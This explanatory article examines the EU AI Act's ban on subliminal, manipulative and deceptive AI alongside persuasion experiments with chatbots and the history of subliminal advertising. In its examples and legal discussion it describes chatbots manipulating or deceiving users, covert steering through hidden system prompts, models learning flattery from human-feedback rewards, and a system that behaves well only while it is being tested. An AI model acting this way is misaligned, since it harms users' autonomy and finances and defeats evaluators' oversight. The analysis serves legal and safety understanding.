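# Bans on subliminal AI techniques and the evidence on how language models persuade

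## The question and the terms

Subliminal influence is influence through a stimulus that a person does not consciously perceive, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. European Union media law forbids it in commercial communications. Since February 2025, a clause in the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has also banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.

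In the same period, researchers have measured how far conversation with an AI chatbot changes what people think. Users of a text chatbot can read and reread its replies, and nothing in the exchange lies below the threshold of perception. Since the law forbids influence "beyond a person's consciousness", does it miss what matters? An answer needs both the legal text and the experiments, but lawyers and experimenters use several of the same words in different senses.

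Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, here called the manipulation ban, prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" methods. It applies only where the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 under *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal named only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones.

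"Subliminal" itself has a narrow and a broad sense. The EU AI Act's *Recital 29*, a paragraph of the law's explanatory preamble, uses the narrow one: sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. The European Commission, the EU's executive, goes further in its guidelines on the prohibited practices, which Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, dates to 4 February 2025 and describes as non-binding. For the Commission a technique can be subliminal if the person stays unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects on her decisions and opinions. Its examples include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that the person overlooks another. A typed reply can hardly be subliminal in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense it might be. ("Subliminal learning", a term from machine learning for one model passing traits to another through training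 data, is a different matter.)

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large quantities of text, to predict what text comes next. Most current chatbots run on one. Developers first train a base model on that prediction task, then shape its behaviour with further training, called post-training. They may reward helpful answers, for example, or, in a study of persuasion, the answers that persuade readers most. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It changes the model's behaviour without further training. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used system prompts to make one Google model persuade in two different ways. Both prompts gave the model an aim that participants did not know about. One also directed it to use specific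 manipulative tactics, while the other told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and covert steering

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The possibility of resisting separates it from coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives. Some philosophers reserve "persuasion" for honest argument, while some scholars stretch it to include force.

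Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her savings from a deposit account into an investment fund. If the chatbot's replies tend to make her more willing to buy, that is persuasion, whatever method it uses.

The chatbot is using rational persuasion if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. For example, it might tell her the fund's fees, its returns over twenty years and the chance of a loss, and let her weigh them. Rational persuasion can involve emotion, since El-Sayed and colleagues allow that a person can reason well and still take feelings into account. But she must be able to follow the argument, and they class technical reasoning she cannot understand as manipulation in disguise.

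The chatbot manipulates her if it gets round or weakens her reasoning. It might ask her to picture her children paying for her care because she hesitated, or insist that everyone else her age has already moved their money. El-Sayed and colleagues set three conditions for a manipulative output: it is likely to change or reinforce the user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour; it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the quality or independence of the user's decision. They take from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby a distinction between influence that bypasses reason by working outside awareness and influence that counters reason by stirring a feeling the person notices but acts on against her better judgement. A flashed image bypasses reason, while the appeal to guilt in the savings example counters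 it through text the woman can read in full.

Deception is manipulation that works by giving someone a false belief. For example, the chatbot might assure her that the state guarantees the fund when it does not. The two terms need separating because the guilt appeal, though manipulative, may contain no false statement.

Covert steering means using messages the user can perceive to push her towards an aim that nobody has told her about. For example, the fund's seller might run the chatbot and write a system prompt that favours this fund, while the woman believes the chatbot is a neutral adviser. This would be covert steering even if everything the chatbot told her were true.

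A chatbot that uses good evidence to serve a hidden purpose could meet one definition of rational persuasion and fail another. The 2024 account defines rational persuasion by the quality of the evidence, not by the persuader's openness about its aims. Two years later, Akbulut and colleagues built on that account and added that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. A hidden purpose does not automatically make the chatbot manipulative. Several philosophers treat covertness as part of manipulation, but Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples, and El-Sayed and colleagues leave it out of their three conditions. They do list cherry-picking among the ways a model can alter the choices a person sees, so the selection of true facts may matter as much as their truth. "Covert steering" is best kept as a separate label for cases where the aim is hidden, whether or not they are also manipulation.

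El-Sayed and colleagues concede that even the central distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. A long chat with a language model can mix the two in the same way, and measuring how much the user was persuaded will not separate them.

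The European Commission's guidelines contrast persuasion with manipulation, whereas the researchers treat manipulation as a form of persuasion. Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it must give accurate information, explain the system's objectives and functioning, and leave people free to judge. The last requirement is closer to the 2026 research definition than to the 2024 one. The legal and research definitions also treat intention differently. Akbulut and colleagues refer to deliberately circumventing a person's capacity to reason and deliberately causing false beliefs. The Commission includes false or misleading information that merely has the effect of deceiving people, and it accepts that an AI system may deceive without any human wanting it to.

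### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm occurs when the persuader bypasses or overrides a person's judgement, which injures her autonomy whatever she goes on to do. Outcome harm is the harm that results from the persuasion, such as lost money, illness or violence.

Process harm and outcome harm can occur separately. If a chatbot gives a man sound reasons to eat more healthily and he then develops an eating disorder, he suffers outcome harm without process harm. If it shames him into exercise that does him good, he still suffers process harm. In this scheme, manipulation always involves process harm and may also cause outcome harm, while rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm.

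El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to the process, partly for practical reasons. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight, and a developer cannot foresee which user will ask. People also agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which outcomes count as harmful. And a developer can inspect a model's replies before release, when nobody has yet acted on them. These are good reasons for a company testing a product, but they carry less weight for a legislator deciding when to impose a fine, because a manipulative reply that influences nobody may be wrong but not serious.

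The AI Act's ban on manipulation depends on both the outcome and the process. Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly through harmful outcomes, and the ban does apply only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. But it also requires a certain kind of technique and an impaired ability to make an informed decision, which are part of the process.

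Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm and outcome harm separately in their experiments. For process harm, they count manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics in the model's replies such as appeals to guilt or fear. For outcome harm, they use the change in participants' beliefs and behaviour relative to a comparison group as a proxy. They call this proxy "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative" because participants may have responded to the honest arguments in the conversation. Researchers cannot ethically inflict real damage on volunteers, so the outcomes they study fall short, by design, of the "significant harm" that the law requires. Such experiments can show that a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, and by what means, but whether those changes would do serious damage outside the laboratory is always a further inference.

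### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments. Researchers recruit participants, often through websites that pay people for small online tasks, and ask them to rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each participant at random to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, while the control group often talks with a chatbot about an unrelated subject. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

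Random assignment allows researchers to infer cause. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody has measured, so a difference at the end probably comes from the conversation. Comparison with a control group also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because people answer differently the second time they are asked.

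In an invented example, both groups start at an average of 48. After the conversation the treatment group averages 56 and the control group 50. The treatment group rose by 8 points and the control group by 2, so the persuasive effect is 6, which researchers usually report as 6 percentage points, or 6 pp. This does not mean that 6 per cent of people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 6 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 60 while the others stayed put.

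Any such figure is an estimate, because another sample of people would have given a slightly different one. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: if researchers ran the same experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. For a simple comparison of two averages, the interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and the standard error is

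√(s²/n₁ + s²/n₀),

where s is the spread of individual answers (their standard deviation) and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups. With a spread of 25 points and 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 1.1, and the interval around the 6-point effect runs from roughly 3.8 to 8.2. With 100 people in each group it runs from about −0.9 to 12.9. That second interval includes zero, so the smaller experiment could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can narrow the interval without recruiting anyone by taking account of each person's first answer, which usually predicts the second one well.

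Researchers preregister a study by publishing a plan, before they collect the data, that states what they will compare and how. This guards against chance findings, because a team that measures twenty things and tries several methods of analysis will often find an apparent effect by luck. Readers can use the plan to tell the planned tests from those the team thought of later.

The meaning of a measured persuasive effect depends on the control group. If control participants have an unrelated conversation, the effect includes everything the persuasive conversation did, including delivering information. In the stricter comparison used by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants turned over information cards that leaned towards one side, so the effect measures what the chatbot adds to one-sided reading. Two studies can therefore report different numbers for equally persuasive models.

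The scale records what people report, but the manipulation ban concerns decisions, so some experiments add a behavioural measure. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants had at least five exchanges with the model and were then asked for a commitment in principle, followed by one that involved money. When researchers pay people to take part, they also ensure that those people read what the chatbot writes. Such experiments measure how strongly a persuader moves each person it talks to, but not its reach, which is the number of people it could get to talk to it.

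## Subliminal advertising: the scare, the bans and the experiments

The word "subliminal" reached European law from the regulation of advertising, where it became notorious through one claim about popcorn. At a press conference on 12 September 1957, the American market researcher James Vicary said that for six weeks that summer he had arranged for the slogans "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" to flash every five seconds during the film *Picnic* at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Each flash was too short to read. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* gives its length as three milliseconds, while Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* gives 1/3,000 of a second, about a tenth as long. Some 45,000 people attended during the test, and Vicary reported that popcorn sales rose by 57.5 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 per cent.

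Vicary never released the data. According to Rogers (1992), he said the details were part of a patent application for his projector and had to stay secret, though he assured reporters that he had used "sound statistical controls". The encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal* notes that he mentioned neither a control group of people who had not seen the messages nor sales figures from earlier, comparable weeks. Without these, a hot summer or a popular film could explain the rise.

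Other researchers failed to reproduce the result. The cinema's manager later denied that the test had taken place. In 1962 Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* that the experiment had been a "gimmick" and that he had collected too little data to be meaningful.

Within weeks of the press conference, Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, wrote that such advertising would break into "the deepest and most private parts of the human mind". The Central Intelligence Agency produced a report on whether subliminal perception had operational uses. The 1962 admission received far less attention than the original claim, and many people in Europe and the United States went on believing that the technique worked.

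### The bans

Broadcasters and governments acted before anyone had good evidence either way. According to Scientific American, the United Kingdom, Australia and the US National Association of Broadcasters all banned subliminal advertising in response to the outcry. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* dates the American ban to June 1958 and suggests that the industry could repair its image by denouncing the technique, and lost nothing by doing so because the technique seemed not to work. Later that year, a panel at the American Psychological Association's convention saw no visible danger to the public and little chance that the technique would ever be effective.

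The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, did not state its position until January 1974. After complaints that television stations had carried a subliminal advertisement, it issued a policy statement calling such techniques "contrary to the public interest". British law now has broader wording. The Communications Act 2003 requires television and radio standards to rule out techniques that convey a message to people, or otherwise influence their minds, without their being aware, or "fully aware", of what has happened. The word "fully" could extend the rule to techniques whose audience notices a stimulus without grasping what it is doing, which is closer to the broad sense of "subliminal" than to the narrow one.

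Some legislators also worried about sound. In the 1980s American religious groups feared that rock bands were recording satanic messages backwards on their albums, a practice known as backmasking. California restricted it in 1983. Arkansas, Texas and Canada considered bans or warning labels that year, but the proposals were withdrawn after psychologists reported finding no such messages. Parents also sued the musician Ozzy Osbourne and the band Judas Priest over suicides they blamed on hidden lyrics, and the courts dismissed the cases for lack of evidence that backmasking had any effect.

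The European Union's ban on subliminal techniques began in television law, with a 1989 directive on cross-border broadcasting that required member states to prohibit them in advertising. Its successor, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010, keeps the prohibition in Article 9 for audiovisual commercial communications generally. The AI Act later adopted the phrase "subliminal techniques". Radel-Cormann notes that the Commission's guidelines present the Act's manipulation ban as support for the directive's aims, and that their example of a visual subliminal message is essentially Vicary's cinema trick, an image or text flashed during video playback that is technically visible but too quick for the conscious mind to register.

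### What the experiments found

Expert opinion stayed divided for decades. In 1984 an official of the FCC's Mass Media Bureau told a congressional committee that scientists had considerable doubt about the technique, but three other witnesses cited studies in its favour. Of nine academic reviews, five judged subliminal advertising ineffective and four disagreed. Trappey (1996) reported these counts in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, but argued that counting verdicts was the wrong method because it ignores each study's size and the size of the effect it found.

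Trappey's meta-analysis combined the results of separate experiments into one estimate. The experiments had to expose people to a subliminal brand name, product image or similar stimulus and then measure choice, such as picking a brand or stating an intention to buy. Vicary's test could not be included because he had never supplied the statistics. Nine articles qualified, with 23 results and a combined sample of 3,565.

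Trappey expressed each result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups divided by the spread of individual answers. The pooled estimate is a weighted average,

d̄ = Σ(wᵢdᵢ) / Σwᵢ,

in which each weight wᵢ is one divided by the variance of that result, so that precise studies count for more. The answer was 0.0045, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

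The 23 results differed more than chance would explain. Trappey traced much of this variation to two results, both from one article, in which the hidden stimulus had apparently put people off. Without them the estimate rose to 0.117, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.19. Trappey translated this into an increase in "success" from 47 to 53 per cent and called it negligible. An advertiser might disagree, because a gain of six points in market share would be worth a great deal, so the conclusion depends on how far one trusts the small positive estimate.

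Trappey's estimate may be too high or too low. Ten of the 23 results come from a single article that measured only intentions to buy snacks and other foods. Another result, from a sample of 355, appears inconsistent because it is marked as significant support for subliminal advertising but has a negative effect size of −0.29. If the minus sign is a mistake, a rough recalculation weighted by sample size gives an estimate near 0.06 for all 23 results and near 0.2 for the remaining 21. Even the higher figure is at the top of the range that Trappey counts as small.

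In the 1980s companies sold self-help cassettes of music or other sound with hidden spoken messages that were supposed to improve the listener's memory or self-esteem. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald and colleagues (1991) tested such tapes over a period of weeks on 237 people who wanted the improvement on offer. They swapped some of the labels, so some participants who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. The test was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers dealing with them knew who had which tape.

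After about a month, neither kind of tape had produced its advertised effect. Memory and self-esteem scores improved somewhat whichever tape participants used, and more than a third of participants believed they had improved in the area named on the label. The swapped labels make the study persuasive. If the researchers had only asked satisfied customers, they would have concluded that the tapes worked.

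Interest revived in the 2000s, when psychologists asked whether a hidden message might work on people who already wanted something. In 2001 a Dutch team flashed the words "cola" and "drink" at students during a computer test. The students became more likely to ask for a drink, but no more likely to ask for cola. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, suspected that Coca-Cola was already so familiar that flashing its name could have no effect. They chose Lipton Ice instead, an iced tea that people considered thirst-quenching but rarely their first choice. During an attention task, they repeatedly flashed the brand name for 23 milliseconds to half the participants and nonsense syllables to the other half. When participants then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water, the brand name raised the share choosing Lipton Ice, but only among thirsty participants.

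In a second experiment, the team gave some participants salt to make them thirsty. A co-author reports in Scientific American that the effects were large.

| Participants | Saw the hidden brand name | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | more than 80% chose Lipton Ice | 30% |
| Not thirsty | about half | 20% |

Thirst looks less necessary here than in the first experiment, since the brand name seems to have moved people who were not thirsty by about 30 points as well. Later work by members of the same group found the effect only in thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but did not drink it regularly. The researchers could not influence those who already called it their favourite.

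The most recent direct replication casts doubt on the effect. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, a 2024 conference poster by Huestegge, describes two experiments with a well-known drink brand. The first, with 230 people, varied thirst and found some hints of an effect. The second, with 146 people, kept only the very thirsty condition, where the effect should have been strongest, and found none. The abstract gives no effect sizes. If the second experiment split its participants evenly, the margin of error on a difference in choice would be about 16 percentage points either way. It could have missed a modest effect, but would have been unlikely to miss a 50-point gap like the one in the iced-tea study.

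Participants in such experiments may also be aware of the stimuli. *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, 2025) reviews experiments that use hidden words to study how people process grammar, and examines how reliably researchers measured whether participants could see the words. It casts doubt on earlier claims that the effects show automatic, unconscious processing. The review does not cover advertising, but researchers on brand choice must also show that nobody saw the word.

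### How a hidden word can influence a choice

Laboratory studies usually hide one stimulus among others. University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) describes how Greenwald, Sean Draine and Richard Abrams did this with more than 300 volunteers. They flashed a string of 15 consonants on a computer screen, then a word, then another string of consonants. The strings act as a mask, which keeps the viewer from consciously reading the word. A visible target word followed immediately, and the volunteer had to classify it, for example as a man's or a woman's name. The hidden word is called a prime because it prepares the mind for what comes next.

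People who took half a second or slightly longer to answer normally made errors about 5 per cent of the time. When Greenwald's team forced them to answer in four-tenths of a second, the error rate rose sharply if the prime and target clashed, as when a female name preceded a male one. The volunteers had evidently taken in something of the prime's meaning. But the prime's influence faded in about a tenth of a second, so the target had to follow within that time.

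The effect in the iced-tea experiments takes more steps. The hidden name first makes the brand easier to recall. When a thirsty person then looks for a drink, the brand that comes to mind most quickly has an advantage. The name has little effect on someone who isn't thirsty, or on someone who always drinks Coca-Cola, since that brand will come to mind first anyway. The person must also choose soon, before the advantage disappears. The hidden message doesn't make people thirsty or give them a reason to prefer one drink, and Scientific American concludes that a subliminal television advertisement could hardly affect a shopping trip days later.

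These two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the effect of a hidden word fades in a tenth of a second, a brand name should not still affect a choice made after the task has finished. Repeated flashes and a strong existing need might make the effect last longer, but the Washington result gives some reason to take Huestegge's failed replication seriously. Greenwald also thought "eat popcorn" was too complex for people to decipher unconsciously. "Lipton Ice" is also two words, though a familiar brand name may function as a single label.

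On either account, a subliminal message cannot convey an argument. To weigh an investment fund's fees against its past returns, a person must understand several claims, relate them to one another and draw a conclusion. Greenwald describes unconscious processing as limited to simple operations, and a masked word can at most make an idea the person already has easier to bring to mind. Any persuasion a chatbot achieves with paragraphs of text must therefore work in some other way.

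### Whether a weak technique should be banned

The bans may be justified even though the evidence that subliminal advertising works is weak. Cousins objected to intrusion into the mind, and his objection holds even if the ads sold no extra popcorn. Similarly, the FCC said in 1974 that subliminal broadcasts were intended to deceive, whether or not they worked. On this view, people are entitled to notice attempts to influence them so that they can resist or ignore them, and hidden advertising denies them that chance. A ban also places little burden on advertisers, because they can still make honest claims openly.

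El-Sayed and colleagues' idea of process harm seems to support this, but only up to a point. If a flashed slogan has no influence, it has not bypassed anyone's judgement, so the wrong must lie in the attempt, much as it is wrong to try a stranger's front door even if it is locked. That will not satisfy someone who thinks the law should punish only real injuries.

Another objection is that unnoticed influences are everywhere. In a British supermarket, researchers played French accordion music on some days and German brass bands on others. Shoppers bought more French wine on the French days and more German wine on the German days, yet very few could say afterwards whether they had heard any music. This influence was subliminal in the broad sense, although anyone could have heard the music. A ban on everything that works without awareness would therefore cover music in shops. Defenders of the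 narrow ban can answer that shoppers who pay attention will hear the music but could not detect a well-masked slogan.

A warning may also protect people. The Psychologist reports that Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues flashed the name of a soft drink to students for 17 milliseconds, after warning half of them that a subliminal message was coming and could affect their behaviour. The study had 173 participants, including a control group, and the choice of drink was hypothetical. The warning protected thirsty students from the message's influence. This gives some support for requiring disclosure instead of banning subliminal messages, although advertisers would have little reason to use hidden messages if they had to announce them.

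Article 9 of the media directive fits the argument from autonomy well, since it forbids the technique whether or not anyone is harmed. Radel-Cormann explains the AI Act's prohibitions as a response to threats to European values and fundamental rights. Even so, the Act's manipulation ban fits the argument from autonomy less well, because its harm condition excludes hidden messages that are merely disrespectful.

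## What the EU's ban on manipulative AI says and how it is read

Harm is not enough by itself to bring an AI system under the manipulation ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
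2. The system deploys a subliminal technique, a purposefully manipulative technique or a deceptive one.
3. The technique aims to distort materially how a person or group behaves, or has that effect. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

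All four conditions must hold. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth condition.

Suppose the savings chatbot falsely tells the woman that the state guarantees the fund. If she had already decided to buy, the lie did not change her decision. If it did change her mind but she invested only fifty euros, she has probably not suffered significant harm. Her case alone would not trigger the ban either way, but an authority would also consider how the chatbot was likely to affect other customers.

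The Commission describes its examples as indicative and expects authorities to assess each case on its facts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the ban.

### From the 2021 draft to the final text

The Commission's original proposal was much shorter and covered only subliminal techniques, and only where someone used them "in order to" distort behaviour. Cohen (2023) agreed that the draft targeted two defining features of manipulation, hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but argued that it had fundamental flaws and was poorly designed for the threat from manipulative AI.

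The European Parliament rewrote the ban in June 2023, and most of its wording survived into the final Act.

| | Proposal, 2021 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As in Parliament's text |
| Link to behaviour | Used in order to distort it | Objective or effect of distorting it | As in Parliament's text |
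| Whose behaviour | A person's | A person's or a group's | As in Parliament's text |
| Informed decision | Not mentioned | Ability appreciably impaired | As in Parliament's text |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Probability of harm | Likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |
| Therapy | No exemption | Exemption for approved therapy with consent | Recital 29 leaves lawful medical treatment alone |

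Most of these changes widened the ban. An authority no longer has to show that anyone meant to distort behaviour, and financial loss now counts as harm. But the ban now requires that a person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired and that the harm be "significant". Under the 2021 wording, a less serious psychological injury might have been enough if a subliminal technique had caused it.

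Article 5(1)(b), a companion ban, prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in significantly harmful ways. Parliament wanted it to cover vulnerabilities connected with a person's "known or predicted personality traits", which would have mattered for personalised persuasion. The final version covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, urged legislators to go further than Parliament and protect a person's whole psychological profile, including suggestibility, which a company might infer from online behaviour. The Commission accepts that exploiting weaknesses outside the three listed categories may fall under the manipulation ban, so personality may still have some protection.

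### The three kinds of technique

The Act does not define "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques, so the European Commission has defined them itself. A system needs to use only one of the three to meet this condition of the ban.

Besides flashed images, the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include speech masked by other sounds, faint physical sensations that influence a person's emotional state, and changes to a user's sense of time that make them impatient or dependent. In another example, players control a game with a headset that detects brain activity, and an AI system could train them to reveal bank details through their brain signals without noticing. The Commission adds that the ban targets harmful uses of this kind, not brain interfaces in general.

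Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, or objectively aim to do so. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make someone easier to influence. Recital 29 extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. For example, a system might play background audio that increases a user's anxiety. The Commission also mentions "personalised manipulation", in which a system writes highly persuasive messages based on an individual's personal data. The ban covers either example only if the influence goes far enough to create significant harm.

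In the Commission's reading, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which people's judgements of a model's answers determine what it learns to do. If flattery or pressure earns better ratings than honest advice, the model may learn to flatter or pressure its users. However, the Commission excludes "merely incidental" manipulation from the ban, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

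The guidelines give little help in telling learned manipulation from incidental manipulation. Franklin and colleagues offer a more precise test, which looks at incentive, intent and covertness. A system has an incentive to manipulate if changing a person's beliefs or behaviour increased its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as planning towards an objective, whether or not it reasons as a human does. It is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how it is trying to change them. They treat covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, since people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. Their test would let an authority examine what a developer rewarded, which is easier to document than a machine's purpose.

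Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The European Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam, and a system that detects when someone is testing it, behaves well during the test and then resumes the unwanted behaviour.

The Commission says that false statements a language model produces unintentionally, known as hallucinations, may fall outside the ban, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. However, it assumes that the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections.

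Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and deployers to label deepfakes. The Commission considers visible labels a way to reduce the risk of deception, but accepts that some labelled systems could still mislead people badly enough to breach the ban. Krook (2025) is more doubtful in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, citing mixed evidence on whether people trust advice less when they know it comes from an algorithm, and one Meta-funded study in which labels made users trust an application more.

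A label also does not prevent covert steering. The woman with savings would learn from it that her adviser is a machine, but not that the fund's seller wrote its instructions.

### The dispute over "subliminal"

When the draft ban covered only subliminal techniques, its reach depended on what "subliminal" meant. Critics thought the term too narrow to capture the manipulation that legislators had in mind. In response, *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) distinguished the narrow sense of the word from a broad one, in which people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and beliefs.

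Bermúdez and colleagues apply two further tests to techniques that meet the broad definition of subliminal. The first is whether the technique distorts behaviour by significantly reducing the person's capacity to act on her own values. If it does, the second is whether it raises the risk of harm. Shop music could therefore be subliminal in the broad sense without being wrong.

Franklin and colleagues support the broad definition. They argue that the concern should be whether a person knows she is being manipulated, since she can perceive a stimulus clearly and still be manipulated by it. Denemark, in *Regulating the Unseen*, goes further and includes deepfakes, the use of bots to amplify messages, and psychographic microtargeting (matching messages to people's psychological profiles).

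The European Commission has largely adopted the broad definition. Its guidelines repeat the three kinds of unawareness almost word for word, replacing "belief-formation" with "opinion-formation". The Court of Justice could still prefer the narrow one. Recital 29 gives stimuli that people cannot perceive as its example, and most of the Commission's examples involve a hidden or barely noticeable stimulus. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret all the Article 5 prohibitions narrowly, because violating them interferes most with other people's freedoms and leads to the highest fines.

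The broad definition also has a practical weakness: almost any persuasive text might qualify, because few readers could say exactly how a well-written paragraph affected their opinion. Defenders can reply that the conditions on impaired decisions and significant harm would exclude ordinary persuasion. But then the technique condition would add little, and legislators presumably included it for a reason. The word "subliminal" also has less need to be stretched to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques, since Parliament added those separately.

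#### Whether chatbots can be subliminal

Krook argues that it would be difficult to prove that a chatbot uses subliminal techniques, because the conversation takes place in ordinary text that users are consciously aware of. He accepts that the broad definition might cover some conversations, and that future chatbots with animated faces and voices could send social cues that users do not consciously notice.

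Krook also sees a possible exception in conceptual priming, in which exposure to one idea makes related ideas or actions more likely. His example is a 1996 study in which people who saw words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. A chatbot might in theory use religious themes this way to change a user's attitudes. But Krook expects such a claim to be very hard to prove in court, partly because researchers doubt whether subliminal techniques work.

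Users read a chatbot's text consciously, which is a convincing reason to place it outside the narrow definition of subliminal techniques, but these are only one of the ban's three categories. If the savings chatbot asks the woman to picture her children paying for her care, it may be using a purposefully manipulative technique, and if it invents a state guarantee, it may be using a deceptive one, even though she can read both messages in full.

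### Distorted behaviour and impaired decisions

An authority can satisfy the third condition by showing either an objective or an effect. The objective may be that of the provider, the deployer or the system. It need not be written down, and the European Commission distinguishes it from the "intended purpose" in a product's documentation, since companies rarely state that a product manipulates people.

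The effect is enough even if nobody had such an objective. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot designed to encourage a healthy lifestyle. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. Despite its good intentions, the provider would breach the ban if it had not taken appropriate steps to prevent such harm.

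The effects do not need to have happened yet. Authorities must look for sufficient indication that the system can distort behaviour, drawing on scientific knowledge and on information about how people behave in real life. Persuasion experiments and user complaints could therefore serve as evidence.

The ban covers a changed decision only if the change results from a substantial reduction in the person's ability to decide for herself. If the savings chatbot accurately explains the fund's fees and the woman then buys, the explanation may have changed her decision, but she understood her choice better than before. The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, their risks and benefits, and the possible effects of the AI system on the person's behaviour. The last requirement is unusual, because buyers do not normally need to understand how a salesperson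 is influencing them. Franklin and colleagues also require an understanding of the AI's influence, along with comprehension, accurate information and the absence of manipulation.

True statements may not protect a company from the manipulation ban. The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, to help interpret the ban. In *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 judgment under that directive, the Court of Justice held that even accurate information may mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that lists ten true advantages of a fund but omits its main risk could impair a decision. This is only an analogy, and unlike consumer law, the manipulation ban requires significant harm.

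Consumer law also provides the standard of the "average" person, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's judgement. Under the manipulation ban, an authority would usually consider the average member of the group the system targets. That standard does not work well for messages written for one individual, so the Commission allows authorities to consider the effect on that person instead.

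#### Changing opinions without changing decisions

The ban refers to behaviour and decisions. Franklin and colleagues wanted legislators to add preferences, meaning people's conscious and unconscious likes and dislikes. They argue that preferences and behaviour shape each other. For example, a recommendation system learns what a user likes, changes what it shows her, and so changes what she likes next. If an AI system distorts a preference now and the person acts on it years later, a law about behaviour may apply too late.

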